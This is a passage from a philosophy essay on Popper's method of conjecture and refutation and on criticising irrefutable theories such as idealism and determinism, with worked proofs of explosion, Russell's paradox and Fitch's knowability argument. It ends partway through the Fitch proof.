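# Conjecture and refutation in philosophy: can bad ideas be eliminated without experiments?

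## What Popper meant by conjecture and refutation

Conjecture and refutation is the account that the Viennese philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave of how human knowledge grows. People run into a problem, guess at a solution, and then look for what is wrong with the guess. They drop the guesses that fail and keep using the ones that survive until somebody finds a mistake in those too. Popper worked out his account mainly for the natural sciences, where people find many of the mistakes by experiment.

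Philosophers mostly can't rely on experiments. Popper agreed that no experiment can show whether the future is already fixed, or whether there is a world outside one's own mind. He still thought that some answers to such questions were false, and that he was entitled to say so. The reason this is awkward for him becomes clear only after seeing how conjecture and refutation work in science.

A conjecture is a theory that someone proposes as a guess to solve a problem, without deriving it from evidence. A refutation shows that a theory is false by deducing from it a contradiction or something we already know to be false.

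### Why theories start as guesses

A common view in Popper's day was that science works by induction, with scientists inferring general laws from particular observations. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper sided with David Hume's old objection to this view. However many white swans we have seen, it does not follow that all swans are white.

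Adding a principle, roughly that what holds in many observed cases holds in the rest, doesn't close the gap between observed cases and a general law, because that principle is itself a general claim about the world. Supporting it from experience would take another induction, which would need another principle, and so on without end. Calling the law only probable doesn't help either, because the rule that assigns the probability needs the same justification.

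Popper concluded that scientists invent laws and never infer them from observations. A law may begin as a hunch or a myth, and he thought logic had nothing to contribute until there was a definite statement to test.

### The logic of a failed prediction

Suppose a commuter believes that the number 12 bus leaves her stop at 8:05 every weekday. Today is Tuesday, a weekday, so her belief implies that the bus will leave at 8:05 today. This deduction is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A valid deduction can have false premises.

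That guarantee also works backwards. The commuter waits at the stop with an accurate watch, and no bus leaves at 8:05. True premises could not have led to this false conclusion, so at least one premise is false. Logicians call the pattern modus tollens:

> If T, then P.
> Not P.
> Therefore, not T.

T here stands for everything that went into the prediction, both the belief about the bus and the belief about the day. If the commuter is sure it is Tuesday, she has to give up the belief about the bus. If she isn't sure, she has learned only that at least one of the two beliefs is wrong, and working out which is a hard problem.

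Now suppose the bus does leave at 8:05. This doesn't prove T, because the argument "if T then P, P is true, therefore T" is invalid. The bus would also have been on time if the number 12 left at 8:05 only on Tuesdays, or only until the winter timetable came in. Two hundred punctual mornings don't rule out a late bus on the next one, but a single missing bus contradicts "every weekday". Particular statements can contradict a general statement but never prove it, and Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry.

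The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports the philosopher Wesley Salmon's objection that, if past success gives a theory no support, it is unclear why anyone should rely on a well-tested theory to make predictions when infinitely many untested rivals fit the same record. This is a serious objection to Popper's account of which theories to trust, but a much weaker one to his account of which to reject, which is the part that matters for eliminating bad ideas.

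The commuter could also have caught a mistake without going to the stop. If she believes both that the number 12 leaves at 8:05 every weekday and that it never runs on Tuesdays, her beliefs entail that on any Tuesday the bus leaves at 8:05 and does not leave at 8:05. A set of statements is inconsistent when it entails some statement and its negation, and consistent otherwise. In the chapter *Falsifiability*, from the same book, Popper made consistency the first requirement for any theoretical system, empirical or not. His reason was that every statement follows from a contradictory theory, so such a theory conveys no information. A consistent statement can still be false, as "The bus leaves at 8:05 every weekday" is if the bus sometimes leaves late.

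### The four-step schema

Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, compressed the whole process into one line:

> P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT a tentative theory proposed to solve it, and EE the attempt to eliminate errors from that theory. P₂ is the new problem that this criticism reveals. Popper judged progress by the distance between the two problems. The best theories raise questions that are deeper than the original one, and questions that nobody expected.

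Popper thought the pattern of conjecture and refutation was older than human beings. In one of his examples, a species solves the problem of producing offspring so well that parents and offspring threaten to suffocate one another. The solution has created a new problem. Organisms may then develop a way to scatter their young, or several may band together in a common economy, which Popper speculated was how multicellular life began.

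In a fuller version of Popper's schema, several tentative theories (TTa, TTb and so on) respond to the single problem P₁, and each goes through its own round of criticism and leads to its own new problem. This lets a critic compare rivals and notice when one has made little progress. If the new problem P₂b turns out to be the old P₁ in disguise, then TTb has only shifted the problem a little, and Popper allowed that this may sometimes be a decisive objection.

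None of the four steps mentions observation. Popper describes EE as error elimination "especially by way of critical discussion". Experiment is one very good way to eliminate errors where it is available, but a subject without experiments could still follow the schema if it had another way of finding errors.

### What falsifiability separates

Popper traced his interest in testing to Vienna in 1919. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler accounted for the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

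Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. On Sigmund Freud's theory, the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. Admirers saw this as the theories' strength, but he came to see it as their weakness.

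That same year brought the results of Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear to have moved slightly away from it. During a total eclipse astronomers can photograph such stars and compare the plate with one of the same stars at night. Had the shift been definitely absent, Einstein's theory would have been false, and absence was what nearly everybody before Einstein would have expected. (Popper later called this a slight oversimplification, since classical physics yields about half of the effect if light behaves like a stream of projectiles.)

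Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it, whereas no observation could contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow." A true law of nature is also falsifiable, but the observations that would contradict it never occur. Popper wanted scientists to reject a theory only when others could reproduce the effect that contradicted it, not at the first stray report.

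Popper's classification of his own examples is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's argument that psychoanalysis is falsifiable, though unsuccessful. Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, so paranoia should become rarer where society relaxes its sanctions against same-sex relationships, and anyone can check whether it does. Grünbaum was applying Popper's own standard, so his argument disputes how Popper classified Freud's theory but doesn't challenge the standard itself.

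Popper's criterion is also easy to mistake for a test of meaning. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists whom Popper knew and argued with, held that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it. Many readers assumed that Popper was offering falsifiability as a replacement for this test. He protested about this for decades, writing that his criterion "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it". He had a good argument. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable, since a white raven would contradict it. Its negation, "there is a raven that is not black", is not falsifiable, because no search, however long, could rule out a pale raven somewhere else. If falsifiability were the test of meaning, the first sentence would be meaningful and its negation would be meaningless.

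Popper therefore placed metaphysics outside empirical science without dismissing it as worthless. He credited speculative atomism with helping science advance, and he held that a metaphysical theory can later become scientific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was Copernicus's sun-centred universe, which only later yielded predictions that could have shown it false.

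### False and irrefutable

Popper turned to philosophy itself in two radio talks for a Berlin university programme, published in 1958. He discussed five theories that he considered both false and irrefutable. Determinism is the view that the present state of the world fixes its entire future, down to the smallest detail. Idealism is the view that the world is my dream. Irrationalism is the view that instinct, mood or inspiration can give us knowledge of things as they are in themselves, which reason cannot. Voluntarism is the view that this hidden reality is will, and that we experience it in our own acts of will. Nihilism is the view that it is nothingness, and that we experience it in boredom.

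Popper's claim that a theory can be both irrefutable and false seems odd for a rationalist. Presumably a rationalist should refute a theory before calling it false, and accept it if nobody can refute it. Popper's reply depends on distinguishing two senses of "irrefutable".

A theory is logically irrefutable if logic alone cannot refute it, meaning it is consistent. A consistent theory can still be false. "Today is Monday" and "Today is not Monday" are each consistent, but on any day one of them is false.

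A theory is empirically irrefutable if it is compatible with every possible observation. The simplest examples are claims that something exists, with no limit on where or when, such as Popper's "There exists a pearl which is ten times larger than the next largest pearl." If the claim is restricted to the pearls in this box at this moment, you can open the box and refute it. Without the restriction you can't, because even after you search the whole universe, the pearl might be somewhere you are not looking.

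The same holds for the claim that there is a Latin formula which cures all diseases when pronounced in the proper ritual manner. Nobody can try every formula in every manner, so no number of failures contradicts the claim. Hardly anyone believes it, and Popper thought they were right not to. Similarly, people searched for the philosopher's stone for most of two thousand years, and their failure did not strictly disprove its existence.

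Popper admitted that he could not prove the claim about the Latin formula false, but he rejected it because everything we know about diseases counts against it. That knowledge comes from experience, so experience can weigh against a claim that it cannot refute. Calling a claim empirically irrefutable means only that no possible observation contradicts the claim taken by itself.

Popper recognized that an existence claim that is untestable by itself can add testable content to a larger theory. His example in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The bare statement that such an element exists cannot be refuted, like the statement about the giant pearl. Every attempt to find hafnium failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. After that, chemists knew what to look for.

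Determinism has the same form as the Latin formula. Immanuel Kant held that with full knowledge of a man's mind and surroundings we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse. In other words, there exists a true description of the man's present state which, together with true laws of nature, would suffice for the prediction. If our predictions about him fail, the determinist can always answer that we did not have the right description, as Kant in effect did. Indeterminism is no easier to refute. It claims only that some events cannot be predicted this way, and however many events we predict, there may be others that we cannot.

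Popper argues that a philosophical view can be irrefutable and still false. Determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable, but they contradict each other, so one of them must be false. Anyone who defends a view because nobody has been able to disprove it could defend the opposite view in the same way.

### Three kinds of theory

Popper had defined empirical theories as the refutable ones, so philosophical theories are irrefutable by definition, and he conceded that announcing this might sound almost trivial. But the definition only rules out refutation by empirical evidence. A philosophical theory may still contradict itself, and logic could then refute it. The hard cases are theories that neither evidence nor logic can refute.

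He compared them with theories that we do know how to test. In mathematics, people examine a doubtful claim by trying to refute it. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from zero upwards. It holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. If mathematicians can't refute a claim, they try to prove it or to refute its negation. If that fails too, they try again to refute the claim or put the problem aside as too difficult. Their decisions are generally final, and Popper thought that invalid proofs rarely escape detection.

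Empirical science follows much the same procedure, except that scientists can also use observations to try to refute a theory. Popper listed four ways of testing a new theory. Scientists can check whether its conclusions are consistent with each other, whether its logical form makes it an empirical theory rather than, say, an empty truism, whether it would improve on existing theories, and whether its predictions hold up in experiments and practical use. Only the last test needs new observations. Popper held that even in physics, critical thought is the main instrument, and observations matter only as part of an argument.

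Some philosophical theories can be neither proved nor refuted by observation. One reaction is to refuse to discuss such a theory until its author makes it testable. Popper imagined a critic telling Kant that it is not enough to assert that a sufficiently detailed description exists, and that he must produce the description so that others can test it. Popper rejected this demand because the critic assumes that nobody can discuss an irrefutable theory, and that a responsible thinker must replace it with a testable one before discussion can start. He wanted to discuss the theory as it stood, and expected to do so by examining the problem its author had been trying to solve. But he first asked how, if all philosophical theories are irrefutable, we can ever tell the true ones from the false.

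## Popper's answer: judge a theory by the problem it tries to solve

Popper proposed judging a theory by the problem it tries to solve. Suppose a stranger announces that the world is his dream, and won't say why he thinks so or what the claim would explain. We can't discuss the claim, only accept or reject it. Popper conceded that if all philosophical theories came to us like that, we couldn't discuss them either. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), where he reprinted the Berlin talks, he added that the same is true of physics. Someone who saw Newton's equations without knowing what Newton was trying to explain could no more discuss whether they were true than whether the Book of Revelation was.

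Newton wanted one theory that would explain both Galileo's laws for falling bodies and Kepler's laws for the planets. Popper called this kind of background the problem situation, meaning the problem a theory tries to solve together with the assumptions that made it a problem. He held that a theory makes sense only in relation to its problem situation, and that discussing the theory rationally means discussing that relation.

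The comparison with Newton is a little too generous to philosophy. An astronomer who has Newton's equations and knows what the symbols stand for can work out where Mars should be next month and then look. She can find a mistake without having heard of Kepler. A philosophical theory makes no prediction she can check this way, so knowing the problem it tries to solve matters much more.

Popper came to this view late. He published *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in 1934, and in a later note to it, which Botha (1986), in *"Bewitching" or Confusing Metaphysics?*, quotes, he admitted that he had not yet seen that some metaphysical doctrines were "rationally arguable and, in spite of being irrefutable, criticizable". The talks of 1958 explain how to do the criticizing. Once we treat a theory as a proposed solution, Popper wrote, we can ask:

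- Does it solve its problem?
- Does it do so better than other theories?
- Has it only shifted the problem?
- Is the solution simple?
- Is it fruitful?
- Does it contradict other philosophical theories that we need for other problems?

He gave the list quickly and defined none of its terms. Shifting a problem is easy enough to recognise. If I explain why the earth doesn't fall by saying that it rests on an elephant, you will want to know what the elephant stands on. Simplicity and fruitfulness are harder to use, because a false theory can have plenty of both. Newton's theory was simple and enormously fruitful, and Popper thought that it might well be false. These two questions can help us choose between theories, but neither can show that a theory is false. (*Comparing the theories that survive* looks for sharper standards.)

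The question of whether a theory contradicts others we need has more force. If we really can't do without a theory, we have to drop whatever contradicts it. But we may be wrong about which theories we need.

Popper expected philosophy's problems to come from outside philosophy. Batak (2007), in *Metafizikten Bilime Ulaşılabilir mi?*, reports Popper's view that a philosophical school degenerates when its members ignore the problems that arise in mathematics, cosmology, politics, religion and social life. The cases Popper worked through fit this, since Hume's problem was about how people learn and Kant's was about physics.

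### Hume's problem and Kant's problem

Neither George Berkeley nor David Hume set out to tell people that the world was a dream. Berkeley kept insisting that his theory agreed with common sense. Hume admitted that whatever his readers thought while reading him, an hour later they would believe in an external world again. Popper asked what had driven two such reluctant men to idealism, and traced it to an assumption about knowledge. Hume's reasoning, spelled out, goes roughly like this:

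1. All our knowledge consists of sense-impressions and of associations between remembered images.
2. Nobody can construct a world outside the mind from these materials alone.
3. So we have no knowledge of such a world, and what we call the world consists of our own impressions.

Popper thought Hume was an idealist only because he had tried and failed to reduce realism to sense-impressions. Popper criticized step 1 as a poor theory of how we learn and know, and he thought there were better theories that did not lead to idealism.

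Hume's irrationalism has a similar history. Hume believed that people learn by induction, with repetition building up a habit of expecting more of the same. He also proved that nobody can rationally justify induction. Together, these imply that human learning has no rational justification. Popper admired Hume, a calm and rational writer, for honestly accepting a conclusion he can't have wanted. But Popper accepted only the proof and denied that people learn by induction at all. In his view, they guess and correct their guesses. If so, the invalidity of induction doesn't undermine reason.

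This criticism is only as strong as Popper's claim about learning, which is at least partly a claim about psychology. He gave no evidence for it in the talk. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he conjectured that what is true in logic is true in psychology, so since induction is invalid, no person or animal has ever made an induction. This is a poor argument, because people draw invalid inferences all the time, for example when they play roulette. Popper may still be right that we learn by trial and error, but logic alone can't establish that.

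Kant's problem came from Newton's theory, which predicted the orbits of the planets and their moons, including the planets' small departures from Kepler's ellipses. Like almost everyone who understood the theory, Kant believed it was true, and he thought that determinism about the observable world followed unavoidably from it. Yet he never doubted that human beings, as moral agents, are free. He tried to reconcile the two beliefs but, according to Popper, never did so to his own satisfaction.

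Popper's criticism was to ask whether determinism really follows from Newton's theory. He did not show in the talk that it doesn't. He asked his listeners to suppose so for a moment, and said he had no doubt that a clear proof would have persuaded Kant to give up determinism, although logic would not have forced him to. (*Philosophical theories that conflict with tested science* takes up what present-day physics implies about determinism.)

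Popper makes a stronger criticism of Kant in a companion talk. Kant had noticed that Newton's theory says far more than any observations could establish, since it is exact and covers every planet in every solar system. To explain how we could still know it was true, he argued that our intellect imposes laws on nature rather than finding them there, so we are bound to see the world in Newton's way. Then Einstein produced a very different theory that explained the same phenomena well. Even if Einstein's theory is wrong, its success shows that people are not bound to see the world in Newton's way. A historical fact was therefore enough to refute this part of Kant's philosophy. Popper kept the rest in a weaker form, in which we invent laws and try to impose them on nature, with varying success.

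Popper said much less about his two remaining examples. He explained how Arthur Schopenhauer, the source of the theory that reality is will, became an irrationalist in spite of himself. Schopenhauer accepted Kant's view that reason reaches no further than possible experience, but then asked what things are like beyond it, so his answer had to come from something other than reason. Popper advised revising Kant's problem but barely said how. He said he could only pity the nihilists, whose theory Batak identifies as Martin Heidegger's.

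Popper's jokes about them do contain an argument, though. Schopenhauer looked inside himself and found will, tension and excitement, while the existentialists did the same and found boredom. Both concluded that reality is whatever they had found. If the same method leads two people to opposite answers, it is unreliable, and neither has given us a reason to believe his answer.

### Does losing its argument count against a theory?

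Suppose I believe my neighbours are on holiday because their car is gone. Then I learn that the car is at the garage for repairs. I have lost my reason for thinking they are away, but they may still be away. The inference "if A, then T; not A; therefore not T" is invalid.

Most of Popper's criticisms have this limitation. They remove a reason for holding a theory without refuting the theory itself. The world could still be a dream even if Hume's theory of learning is wrong, and the future could still be fixed even if determinism doesn't follow from Newton's theory.

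Popper seems to have no right to count even this much, because he held that nobody can ever give positive support to a theory. Lam defends him in *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism* with an old sceptical argument that extends the regress about induction to every claim. When we try to justify a claim, we either go on giving reasons forever, stop at something we merely assume, or go round in a circle. If that is right, realism and indeterminism have no supporting reasons either, so the lack of them can hardly count against idealism.

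The best reply starts from a distinction Popper drew in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. According to the summary in Grice Club's *grices unpublications on rationality* (2015), Popper admitted that we can never give a positive reason for a theory, meaning a reason to hold it true or probable. But we can often give what he called critical reasons, which are reasons for preferring one theory to another because it has stood up better to criticism.

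On this view, Popper can argue against idealism without saying that it has lost its support. He can say that Hume proposed a theory of knowledge to solve a problem, that the solution was a bad one, and that idealism was one of its unwelcome consequences. Popper's theory of learning deals with the same problem without leading to idealism. Idealism is now a bare assertion like the stranger's, unless somebody finds another problem for it to solve. Realism contradicts idealism, so anyone who prefers realism is committed to calling idealism false, and can do so without having refuted it. That judgment is a guess, as firm as the preference for realism.

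I think this reply works, but it needs something Popper doesn't mention, a rival that contradicts the theory. The better theory of learning doesn't contradict idealism, because a dreamer could learn by trial and error inside the dream. Realism does contradict it, and Hume went back to believing in realism whenever he stopped writing philosophy. Similarly, Kant already believed in human freedom and was looking for a way to keep that belief. Each man's theory required him to give up a belief he wanted to keep, so showing him that this was unnecessary gave him good grounds to return to it. A determinist who never cared about free will would have less reason to change his mind.

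A critic may still suspect that critical reasons are just positive reasons under another name. If surviving criticism has something to do with being true, then it supports a theory after all, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why we should prefer the theories that survive. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer raised a related challenge to Popper's follower David Miller, asking what grounds Popper's own view gives for thinking that it makes sense to test theories at all.

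Miller has been Popper's most uncompromising defender on this point. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, proposes that we stop asking what our theories rest on, which he calls an insoluble problem, and ask how to expose their shortcomings, which we can do. Not all of Popper's sympathisers go that far. *David Miller and Rationality without "Good Reasons"?* disputes Miller's claim that rational action needs arguments but no good reasons, arguing that it is too radical and unacceptable on Popper's own conception of critical rationalism.

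Popper doesn't seem to need an estimate of how likely a theory is to be true. If I want true beliefs, and I have found a fault in one theory and none in its rival, it is sensible to go with the rival. But the fault has to be a real one, such as a failure to solve the problem or a conflict with something else I accept. A bad argument for the theory doesn't count. Popper can use the failure of an argument only by going on to compare the theory with a rival, and in his own examples he leaves much of that comparison to the reader.

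Philosophers who believe in supporting reasons can more easily explain why losing one counts against a theory. Hanna (1969), in *Justificationalism Versus Nonjustificationalism In Philosophy*, argues that we can criticise philosophical positions and also partly justify them. On this view, the loss counts directly, since the theory might have had good reasons and now has one fewer. But it justifies only doubt. To call idealism false, Hanna too would need some reason to favour realism.

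### Old theories with new problems

One theory among Popper's five examples is a response to two different problems. Hume arrived at irrationalism because he could not justify induction, and Schopenhauer arrived at it because he wanted to know what things are like in themselves. Popper's criticism of Hume does not apply to Schopenhauer, so Popper had to diagnose Schopenhauer's argument separately. Determinism can just as easily be a response to a different problem. If a theologian derives it from God's knowledge of the future, that argument still stands when someone shows that determinism doesn't follow from Newton's physics.

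Popper's method differs from refutation because its verdicts depend on the problem a theory is meant to solve. The formula n² + n + 41 fails to give a prime at n = 40 no matter why anyone is interested in it. But the judgment that a theory doesn't solve a problem no longer applies when someone proposes the theory as a solution to a different problem.

Sometimes a rejected theory deserves to come back. Popper gives the example of a basic tenet of astrology in Kepler's day, that the stars and planets influence the earth. Rationalists in the tradition of Aristotle were right to reject astrology, but they were wrong to reject the moon's influence along with it. Galileo belonged to that tradition, so he could not accept that the moon's influence causes the tides, and he tried to explain them by the motion of the earth alone. Newton was uneasy about his own theory of attraction for the same reason.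 Attraction eventually explained so much that rationalists accepted it and forgot where the idea had come from.

Someone could protect a bad theory by moving it to a new problem whenever a critic catches up, much like an ad hoc repair, a change made only to escape a refutation. I think Popper's method has some defense against this. After each move, the critic can compare the theory with existing solutions to the new problem and go through the same list of questions again. If the theory's defender can't name a problem, there is again nothing to discuss. Popper accepted that the critic still can't declare the matter closed. He thought that the discovery of a philosophical problem could be final but that its solution never is. Ribeiro (2014), in *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and its Problems*, similarly reads him as saying that we can discuss whether a metaphysical theory solves its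 problem for the time being.

Botha raises the deeper objection that criticism needs standards, and that critics of a philosophical theory take theirs from their own philosophical outlook. Botha concludes that Popper needs a further criterion to separate good metaphysics from bad, and must also explain how people with different outlooks can criticise each other at all.

Botha is right that Popper gives no neutral standard. Popper's best cases work without one because the critic and the author agree enough about the problem. Kant would have cared whether determinism follows from Newton's theory, and Hume would have wanted a theory of learning that didn't undermine reason. The method stalls when the two sides don't agree on a problem, which is probably why Popper pitied such opponents instead of answering them.

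### Bartley's four checks

William Warren Bartley, an American philosopher who studied under Popper in London, turned this approach into a general method in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962). He wanted to answer the argument that everyone's beliefs finally rest on something they accept without reasons, so a rationalist is in no position to criticise a religious believer or anyone else with an unargued commitment.

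As Hanna explains, Bartley blamed the difficulty on a habit of fusing criticism with justification. Descartes rejected any idea he could not reduce to clear and distinct ideas, and Hume rejected any he could not trace to sense experience. Each criticised ideas by asking whether his chosen authority justified them, but could not criticise the authority itself that way. Bartley thought critics could do without an authority, because they can use modus tollens without having justified anything. The statement a critic takes to be false, and the critic's methods, remain open to criticism.

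Bartley also attacked the idea that a conclusion inherits the good standing of its premises. "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" implies "all orbits of planets are circles", but the second statement covers fewer bodies, so there are fewer ways to refute it and it is less testable than the first. This matters for Kant because Newton's theory was highly testable, but even if determinism did follow from it, that would not make determinism testable.

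How much of this was new is a matter of dispute. Antoni Diller, in *Pancritical rationalism*, argues that the key elements were already in Popper, who had written in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that any assumption can in principle come under criticism. The practical part of Bartley's proposal, at any rate, is a list of four checks to run on any theory:

- **Logic.** Is the theory consistent?
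- **Observation.** Could some observation refute it, and do we know of one that does?
- **Scientific theory.** Does it conflict with a scientific hypothesis, whether or not it seems to conflict with observation?
- **The problem.** What problem is it for, and does it solve it?

Bartley's check of the problem is Popper's method with one added question, whether a theory creates worse difficulties than the ones it removes. John Watkins, who criticised Bartley in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969), quotes the questions for this check. *Comparing the theories that survive* takes it further.

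Observation alone can't eliminate a philosophical theory, but checking the theory against science gets around this. No search could refute the claim that a perpetual motion machine exists somewhere in the universe, just as none could refute the claim about the giant pearl. But the claim contradicts the law of conservation of energy, which physicists can test. Experience counts against the claim when tests fail to refute the law, even though those tests don't support any theory. *Philosophical theories that conflict with tested science* examines both checks together, including what happens when the scientific theory turns out to be wrong.

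We can check a theory's logic without a rival theory or a problem to judge it by. A theory that contradicts itself is false whatever problem we apply it to. *Refutation by contradiction* begins with this check, and two later sections extend it. *Refutation by imagined counterexample* covers general claims that clash with a particular case. *Theories that fail their own test* covers claims that cause problems when we apply them to themselves, and discusses whether Bartley's demand that everything be open to criticism is one of them.

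## Refutation by contradiction

In 1937 Popper presented a paper, *What is Dialectic?*, attacking the account of how ideas and societies develop that Hegel and Marx made famous. In the version Popper described, somebody proposes a thesis, somebody else opposes it with an antithesis, and their conflict leads to a synthesis that preserves the best of both. Popper agreed with the dialecticians that contradictions drive intellectual progress. He thought all criticism consists in pointing out a contradiction, whether within a theory, between it and another theory we have reason to accept, or between it and the facts.

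The dialecticians reasoned that since contradictions are so fruitful, there is no need to avoid them, and that logicians should give up the law that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Popper answered that contradictions are fruitful only for people who refuse to accept them. Suppose a detective's account of a murder puts the suspect in both Paris and Lyon at midnight. She goes back over the evidence because she can't accept both claims. If she could, she would have no reason to change the account, and a colleague who pointed out the contradiction would get the reply Popper imagined: "And why not?"

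She might still wonder what harm one contradiction could do if the rest of her account is in order. Popper gave a short proof that accepting one contradiction commits her to every statement.

### From the sunshine to Caesar

The proof uses two rules of inference. The first lets you infer "p or q" from any statement p, where "or" allows for both to be true. If you bet that a coin will land heads at least once in two tosses, and it lands heads on the first, you have won whatever happens next. The second, called disjunctive syllogism, lets you infer q from "p or q" and "not p". If your keys are in your coat or in the car, and they aren't in your coat, they are in the car.

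Popper then assumed a contradiction and applied the rules:

1. The sun is shining now. (Assumed.)
2. The sun is not shining now. (Assumed.)
3. The sun is shining now or Caesar was a traitor. (From 1, adding an alternative.)
4. Caesar was a traitor. (From 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism.)

The same steps lead to "Caesar was not a traitor", to "2 + 2 = 5" and to any other statement you put in line 3. Logicians call this rule explosion. Popper credited the idea to the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician.

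This is the proof behind Popper's remark that a contradictory theory conveys no information. From a contradictory theory of the weather, you could deduce both rain and no rain for every day of the year, so the theory would not help you decide whether to take an umbrella.

Popper also gave a proof that doesn't use "or". It relies on two rules. The first is that a and b together entail a. The second is that if a and b entail c, then a and not-c entail not-b. For example, "All men are mortal" and "All Athenians are men" together entail "All Athenians are mortal", so anyone who accepts that all men are mortal but denies that all Athenians are must also deny that all Athenians are men. Applying the second rule to the first, with a in place of c, shows that a and not-a entail not-b, whatever b is.

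If a theory entails both a statement and its negation, and they can't both be true, then by modus tollens at least one of the theory's assumptions is false. A critic can establish this without any observation. The argument doesn't rely on explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement. Explosion is a reply to people who see the contradiction but want to keep the theory anyway.

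### Russell's letter to Frege

The German logician Gottlob Frege believed that arithmetic is part of logic. No experiment could test this claim, but Frege tried to prove it by deriving the laws of arithmetic from axioms he took to be purely logical. He published the derivations in the two volumes of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893 and 1903).

One of Frege's axioms, Basic Law V, concerns the extension of a concept, which is roughly the collection of things that fall under it. Under this law, two concepts have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" are different concepts, but they have the same extension because every triangle that falls under one falls under the other. Frege also assumed that every concept has an extension, and treated extensions as objects, which can themselves fall under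 concepts.

In 1902, when the second volume was about to appear, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a difficulty. Most extensions don't fall under their own concepts. The extension of "triangle", for instance, is not a triangle. Some do, such as the extension of "thing that is not a triangle", which is itself not a triangle. Let R be the concept *extension of some concept that it doesn't fall under*, and let r be the extension of R. Does r fall under R?

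1. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F, and r does not fall under F.
2. But r is also the extension of R. So F and R have the same extension, and by Basic Law V exactly the same things fall under both.
3. Since r does not fall under F, it does not fall under R either. This contradicts the supposition, so r does not fall under R.
4. In that case r is the extension of a concept, R itself, that it doesn't fall under. This is all it takes to fall under R, so r falls under R.

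Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, and neither still depends on the supposition, so the contradiction follows from Frege's system alone. Russell didn't need a better theory of arithmetic to show this, and the problem Frege was trying to solve didn't matter. By explosion, the axioms also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

Frege's book still contains all the essential steps of a valid proof of the basic laws of arithmetic from a single consistent principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* explains. Under this principle, which philosophers call Hume's Principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if there is a one-to-one correspondence between the Fs and the Gs. For example, a waiter who sees one fork beside every knife, with none left over, knows without counting that there are as many forks as knives.

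The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics* describes how Crispin Wright and Bob Hale revived Frege's programme in the twentieth century as neo-logicism. They replaced Basic Law V with Hume's Principle. This removes the known contradiction but doesn't settle whether arithmetic is part of logic, because Hume's Principle entails that there are infinitely many objects, and critics doubt that logic alone could tell us this. Another problem for neo-logicists is that the two principles have the same form. Each states when two concepts share an object, which is a number in Hume's Principle and an extension in Basic Law V. Since Basic Law V is inconsistent, having this form isn't a good enough reason to trust Hume's Principle.

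Even Basic Law V has a consistent use. Hamkins (2023), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, proves that a version of it holds within standard set theory for all the concepts that a formula of set theory can define. R can't be one of these concepts, because if it were, Russell's argument would go through again. Strictly, then, Russell refuted the combination of Basic Law V with Frege's generous view of what counts as a concept, and logic didn't determine which of them to blame. (*Choosing which assumption to give up* is about that choice.)

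### Fitch's proof

Most philosophical theories, unlike Frege's, don't contradict themselves. But a critic can sometimes derive a contradiction from a consistent theory by adding a statement that its defenders also accept.

The knowability principle holds that, for every truth, it is possible for somebody to know it. The best-known modern philosopher associated with it is Michael Dummett, who argued that no truth is beyond our ability to verify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) suggests that Berkeley, Kant and the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce arguably held something similar. The principle looks modest, since it allows for any number of truths that nobody ever discovers.

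In 1945 the American logician Frederic Fitch received an anonymous referee's report that contained an argument against the claim that every truth can be known. Fitch published the result in 1963 as one of several theorems in a paper about value. In 2005 researchers identified the referee as Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science.

For example, suppose that an oak had exactly 41,207 leaves at noon yesterday, and that nobody ever finds this out. Then the statement "The oak had 41,207 leaves, and nobody ever knows that it did" is true, but nobody could know it. To know the whole statement, somebody would have to know that the oak had 41,207 leaves, and that would make the second half false.

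For the full proof, let Kp stand for "somebody, at some time, knows that p". The proof relies on four principles. Anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. Whatever somebody knows is true. Whatever we can prove by logic alone is necessarily true. If a statement is necessarily false, it cannot be true.

1. p and not Kp. (Assumed: some truth is never known. Call it p.)
2. If p and not Kp, then possibly K(p and not Kp). (The knowability principle, applied to the whole of line 1.)
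3. Possibly K(p and not Kp). (From 1 and 2.)
4. K(p and not Kp). (Supposed, to see what follows.)
5. Kp and K(not Kp). (From 4, since anyone who knows both together knows each.)
6. Kp and not Kp. (From 5, since whatever somebody knows is true.)
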